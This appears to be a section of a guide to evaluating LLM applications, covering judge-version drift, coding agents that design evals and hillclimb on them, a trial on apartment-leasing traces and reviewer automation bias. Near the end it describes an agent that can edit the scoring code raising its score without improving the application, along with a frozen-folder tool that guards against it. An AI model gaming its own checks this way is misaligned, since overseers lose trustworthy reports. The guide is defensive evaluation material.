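*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. Averages alone can hide this kind of collapse, so the paper proposes an audit of about 200 judge calls on labelled examples before switching versions. If only the severity has changed, the team can recalibrate the scores. If the ranking has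 changed, the team has to score everything again. The team shouldn't use the new version if it no longer separates good work from bad.

Providers can also change a model without notice, so a rise in flags could come from the product or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the current judge repeatedly rescore *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Product changes can't affect these scores, so a lasting shift in them must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

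Anchors can't show that an unchanged judge has become less accurate because its cases got harder. *PromptOps* (2026) also calls this *judge drift*, and lists new user behaviour and new company policies among the causes. The leasing judge could score every old text message exactly as before and still miss failures in the new phone calls. Only new labels can reveal those misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in TPR from 0.70 to 0.50, a team needs about 90 labelled failures from before the change and 90 from after it. If the expert instead labels a random sample of each month's conversations, the sample includes the judge's new mistakes, so PPI++ can give an unbiased failure rate without anyone detecting the change first.

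## Coding agents that run the whole evaluation loop

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and edit code, so it can attempt every step of the loop by itself. Given the leasing assistant's traces and source code, it could find the double bookings, write a test for them, add a tool for cancelling appointments and run the test again, all in one session.

Some developers already work this way. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, gave a Claude Code agent a set of evals and told it to iterate on a program that collects tweets and has Claude Sonnet turn them into a newsletter (*how we used evals and an ai agent*). The agent changed the code, ran experiments, recorded the results and proposed next steps without help. *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) compares the evals in this kind of loop to training data. Each case helps move the *harness* (the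 prompts, tools and code around a model) towards correct behaviour, much as a training example adjusts a model's weights. A harness can also overfit to the evals, as a model can to its training data.

When each evaluation step uses a separate tool, a person moves the notes, categories and labels between tools and has several chances to notice mistakes. An agent that runs every step moves them itself, and people see its work only when it stops to ask for input. Whether they catch mistakes therefore depends heavily on when the agent stops and what it shows them.

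### Anthropic's build-eval and hillclimb commands

In September 2026, Anthropic added two eval commands to a skill for Claude Code, its coding agent. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) explains them. The build-eval command creates an eval inside a team's codebase. The hillclimb command edits the application one change at a time to improve its eval score, and uses held-out examples to catch overfitting.

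The build-eval command has Claude interview the user and then go through four steps:

1. **Collect inputs.** Claude looks first for production transcripts, after asking about data retention and sensitive data. Next come bug reports and support tickets, then five to ten cases that the user writes by hand, and finally cases that Claude makes up from the codebase.
2. **Confirm them.** Claude makes a simple page showing every input and waits for the user to approve it. In Martin's example, the page lists 24 emails for a program that sorts an inbox.
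3. **Choose a grader.** Claude proposes the cheapest one that fits. Code is enough if the output has to be one of a few labels, and a model judge handles open-ended replies. The judge gets a list of checkable claims, not a 1-to-5 scale.
4. **Check the grader.** Claude grades a handful of cases and asks the user about the scores.

The last step gives little evidence that the grader is accurate. If the user sees five grades and agrees with all of them, the grader could still be wrong on up to 45% of cases.

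Martin also lists four signs of a good eval: its tasks resemble production, stronger models and more thinking get higher scores, the best model still falls well short of 100%, and repeated runs give similar results. If a stronger model does no better, Martin suspects ambiguous tasks or a badly calibrated grader. For a leasing team, another possible cause is that nobody gave the models a fact they couldn't infer, such as that the complex has no virtual tours.

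The advice about falling short of 100% applies to evals used to choose between edits, because an eval that every version passes can't show which is better. But a test that guards against an old bug, such as double bookings, should pass every time once the team has fixed the bug, and the team should still keep it.

The test environment has to be reset before each trial to keep results stable. Martin warns that a file or code history left over from an earlier trial can give an agent the answer. For the leasing assistant, a booking left in the test calendar could make the next run look like a double booking.

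Martin also advises against choosing cases just because the current model fails them, since the eval may then measure one model's weak spots. Cases chosen this way can also make an edit look effective when the earlier failures were partly chance. Suppose the assistant gets each of 20 difficult date requests right half the time, and the team chose them after seeing it fail each one once. The same assistant would pass about ten on a second run, and an agent could wrongly credit its first edit with fixing them. The agent should therefore run the unchanged application several times before it edits anything.

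Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what helped, but some changes help only in combination. For example, a new cancellation tool may have no effect until the prompt includes an instruction on when to use it. An agent that discards every edit that doesn't raise the score by itself could remove the tool before adding the instruction.

### Husain and Shankar's eight skills

In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) offer a different set of instructions. They complain that eval tools often push teams towards generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data.

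| Skill | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| evals-start | Looks at the team's situation and picks another skill |
| eval-audit | Inspects existing evals and ranks the problems by severity |
| error-discovery | Builds a review app, picks varied traces and organises the person's notes |
| generate-synthetic-data | Creates varied test inputs |
| write-judge-prompt | Designs a model judge for subjective criteria |
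| validate-evaluator | Compares a judge with human labels and corrects for its errors |
| evaluate-rag | Evaluates applications that retrieve documents before answering |
| build-review-interface | Builds an app in which people can read and annotate traces |

A team with unread traces usually starts with error-discovery, the skill that helps a person choose which traces to read and annotate them, so the team reads conversations before deciding what to test. Later, validate-evaluator splits the labelled data and measures the judge's true positive and true negative rates. This takes far more labels than approving a handful of grades, but it can reveal that a judge misses half the failures.

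A team that already has evals starts with eval-audit. Husain and Shankar suggest giving each area of the audit to a separate subagent and combining the findings into one report. They say the audit catches common problems but isn't a complete solution. An agent can easily notice that a team has no held-out set, but it will have more trouble noticing that the expert labelled nine conversations under an old handoff policy.

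A skill is advice to a model, so the agent may not follow it. The set also depends on somebody having time to label. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which announces an earlier tool for writing evals, points out that most people who write skills are experts in their subject, not engineers. They often can't tell whether a skill still works with a new model or whether an edit improved it. A property manager is in a similar position, and a rough eval built by an agent may be better for them than none.

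### The trial on leasing traces

*Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a livestream in which Husain and Isaac Flath tried Anthropic's commands on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Claude first listed several possible failures and prompted them to choose one to turn into an eval. They hadn't read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether any of the failures was real or worth the effort. They chose the recommended option, rules for transferring calls, because they expected typical users to accept the recommendation.

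Claude then put the conversations into text files and asked them to skim one and report any wrong labels in the chat. They had to read long conversations in one window and type corrections in another, so they asked for a web app, which Claude built. Later it showed them the total counts for each label and asked, "Would you have scored any case differently?" They couldn't answer without seeing the conversations behind the counts.

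The eval itself combined four checks, and a call passed only if it passed all of them. Husain would have preferred one check per eval, or at least to separate the one that needs a model judge from the three that code can do. The table shows how the combined score can hide a change. (The failure counts are invented for illustration, and assume that no call fails two checks.)

| Check on 100 transferred calls | Method | Failures before edit | Failures after edit |
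|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the caller to confirm exactly once | Model judge | 10 | 4 |
| Says nothing between consent and transfer | Code | 3 | 3 |
| Stays silent during and after the transfer | Code | 2 | 8 |
| Doesn't mention the workings of its tools | Code | 5 | 5 |
| Calls that pass everything | | 80 | 80 |

The edit made one problem better and another worse, but the overall score was 80% both before and after. An agent that looks only at this score would conclude that the edit had no effect.

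The assistant also got full marks on any call that didn't need a transfer, as long as it didn't make one. If 60 of 100 test calls don't need a transfer, an assistant that never transfers anybody scores at least 60%. The team should therefore report scores separately for calls that need a transfer and calls that don't.

Even so, the tool found problems with human handoffs, formatting and voice calls that other automated approaches had missed, and Husain called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that searches for issues in one go. He doesn't say how many problems it found, how many of its suggestions were wrong or what it missed. The trial was one session on one product, and he also publishes the competing skills.

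For the other approaches, Husain links to *Do Automated Evals Work?*, a study hosted by his company, Parlance Labs. According to Hamel's Blog, the study compares automated eval results with people's labels on 100 traces. A sample of that size can expose a tool that misses most common failures, but it is too small to show much about rarer ones. If ten traces contain a missed handoff and a tool finds five of them, its true detection rate could be from about 24% to 76%.

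Husain decided not to use Anthropic's tool yet. Its author told him he would update it in response to the criticism, so the order of steps and the review screens may have changed since the trial. A team can also avoid the first problem by asking the agent for evidence before choosing an eval. For each suggested failure, the agent could give a count, a few complete conversations and the exact message that went wrong.

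### What a person's approval is worth

These tools rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestions too readily (*automation bias*). They may therefore approve a suggestion only because it looks reasonable. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4's arguments persuaded some people to reconsider their verdicts.

Deference also makes a judge look better than it is. In the first invented table of 100 leasing traces, the judge and the expert worked separately and disagreed on 14. Suppose the expert instead sees the judge's labels first and corrects only half of those 14, three of the six missed failures and four of the eight false alarms. (These figures are also invented.)

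| Measure | Expert labels separately | Expert reviews the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 93% |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| True negative rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The judge is the same in both columns. The mistake then carries over into the team's estimate of how often the product fails. If 3.1% of new conversations contain a missed handoff, this judge flags 11.9% of all new conversations. Correcting that figure with the rates in the last column gives about 8.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

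A team can measure how much its expert defers to the judge by showing the judge's labels on a random half of the conversations, hiding them on the rest, and comparing how often the expert agrees with the judge in each half. However, the team would need about 300 conversations in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 86% to 93%.

Planting errors takes less work. A colleague changes 20 labels that everyone has already agreed on, mixes them in with the others and counts how many the expert corrects. If the expert catches ten, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 70%. That range is wide, but it shows that the expert's approval alone isn't enough to establish that the judge is reliable. The colleague has to restore the correct labels afterwards.

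The most direct remedy is to hide the judge's verdict until the expert has recorded one. The expert can then read the judge's reason and fix a plain mistake, as long as the app saves both of the expert's verdicts and the team uses the first to measure agreement. Error Discovery similarly withholds the agent's suggestions for the first 30 traces.

Husain wants people to label conversations in a web app that shows the text and the verdict side by side. For the leasing assistant, the app should also show the calendar, so that the expert can see a double booking. It could ask the expert to click on the message that decided the verdict, which is hard to do without reading the conversation. Each feature adds a little work, and the planted errors can show whether that feature helps.

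### When one model defines, grades and fixes the failure

Suppose an agent looks at conversations in which renters ask for the video link to their tour and never get one. Nobody has told the agent that the complex offers only in-person tours. (The example is invented for illustration.)

1. It defines the failure as "doesn't tell the renter how to join a virtual tour".
2. It writes a judge that passes a conversation if the assistant promises to send a link.
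3. It adds a line to the assistant's prompt: "After booking a virtual tour, say that a video link will follow."

The score rises from 40% to 95%, and more renters wait at home for a link that never arrives. Each step is reasonable given the one before. Held-out conversations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same judge would score them.

A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If an agent gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. Later steps could catch some of the earlier mistakes, but only if they aren't prone to the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a problem. All three will miss it 0.8% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time, the same as a single reviewer, if they miss it because they all lack the same fact.

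Martin says the judge shouldn't be the model being tested. This protects against a judge's preference for its own writing, but it wouldn't help with the virtual tours, because another company's model would make the same mistake if it had the same incomplete information.

A property manager could stop this loop at the first step by reading two or three of the conversations and pointing out that the building doesn't offer virtual tours. The agent can also write a few lines of code to check every tour offered in the test conversations against a list of available tour types, but the manager or someone else who knows the building has to supply that list.

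### Checks the agent can't change

An agent that can edit the scoring code can raise its score, even by accident, without improving the application. The Python tool *hills* is designed to prevent this. A team using it puts the task description, the scoring code and any data that the agent mustn't see into a folder called a hill, then freezes the folder before the agent starts.

Freezing the definition doesn't fix a bad one, so the agent in the virtual-tour example would still get its 95%. The team will also sometimes need to change the definition because of criteria drift. It can do this between runs, then rescore the old and new versions of the assistant under the new definition so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the assistant.

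Hidden data also loses its value if the agent keeps getting scores on it. In the earlier example of date requests, ten useless edits had a 16% chance of producing at least one that looked good by luck. If an agent tries 100 useless edits overnight, the chance rises to about 83%. The team should set aside some cases whose scores the agent never sees, and use them only once, to test the version the team wants to release.

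None of these tests can show whether renters are better off. To find out, a team can run an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that teams can skip this step, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop holding over time.

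Random noise can also make a good eval look bad. In Schultzberg's example, an eval accounts for 60% of the true differences in online results, but a simple calculation puts its share at 24%. This could happen if only 40% of the measured variation were real, since 60% of 40% is 24%. A weak measured relationship between an eval's scores and what users do is therefore not enough reason to discard the eval.

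An agent that writes many edits makes live tests more important, because most ideas don't work. At Spotify, about 12% of A/B tests end in a positive result that the company ships. Suppose 12 of an agent's 100 edits would help renters, and 80% of the helpful edits and 20% of the others pass the eval. (Both pass rates are invented.) About 10 helpful edits and 18 that don't help would pass, so about one in three passing edits would be worth shipping.

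Testing edits on live users takes much longer than the agent takes to write them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in tour bookings from 10% to 11% of conversations, a leasing team needs about 15,000 conversations with each version. At 5,000 conversations a day split between the two versions, that takes six days. The agent could write hundreds of edits in that time, so the team should combine the most promising ones into a single version and test that.
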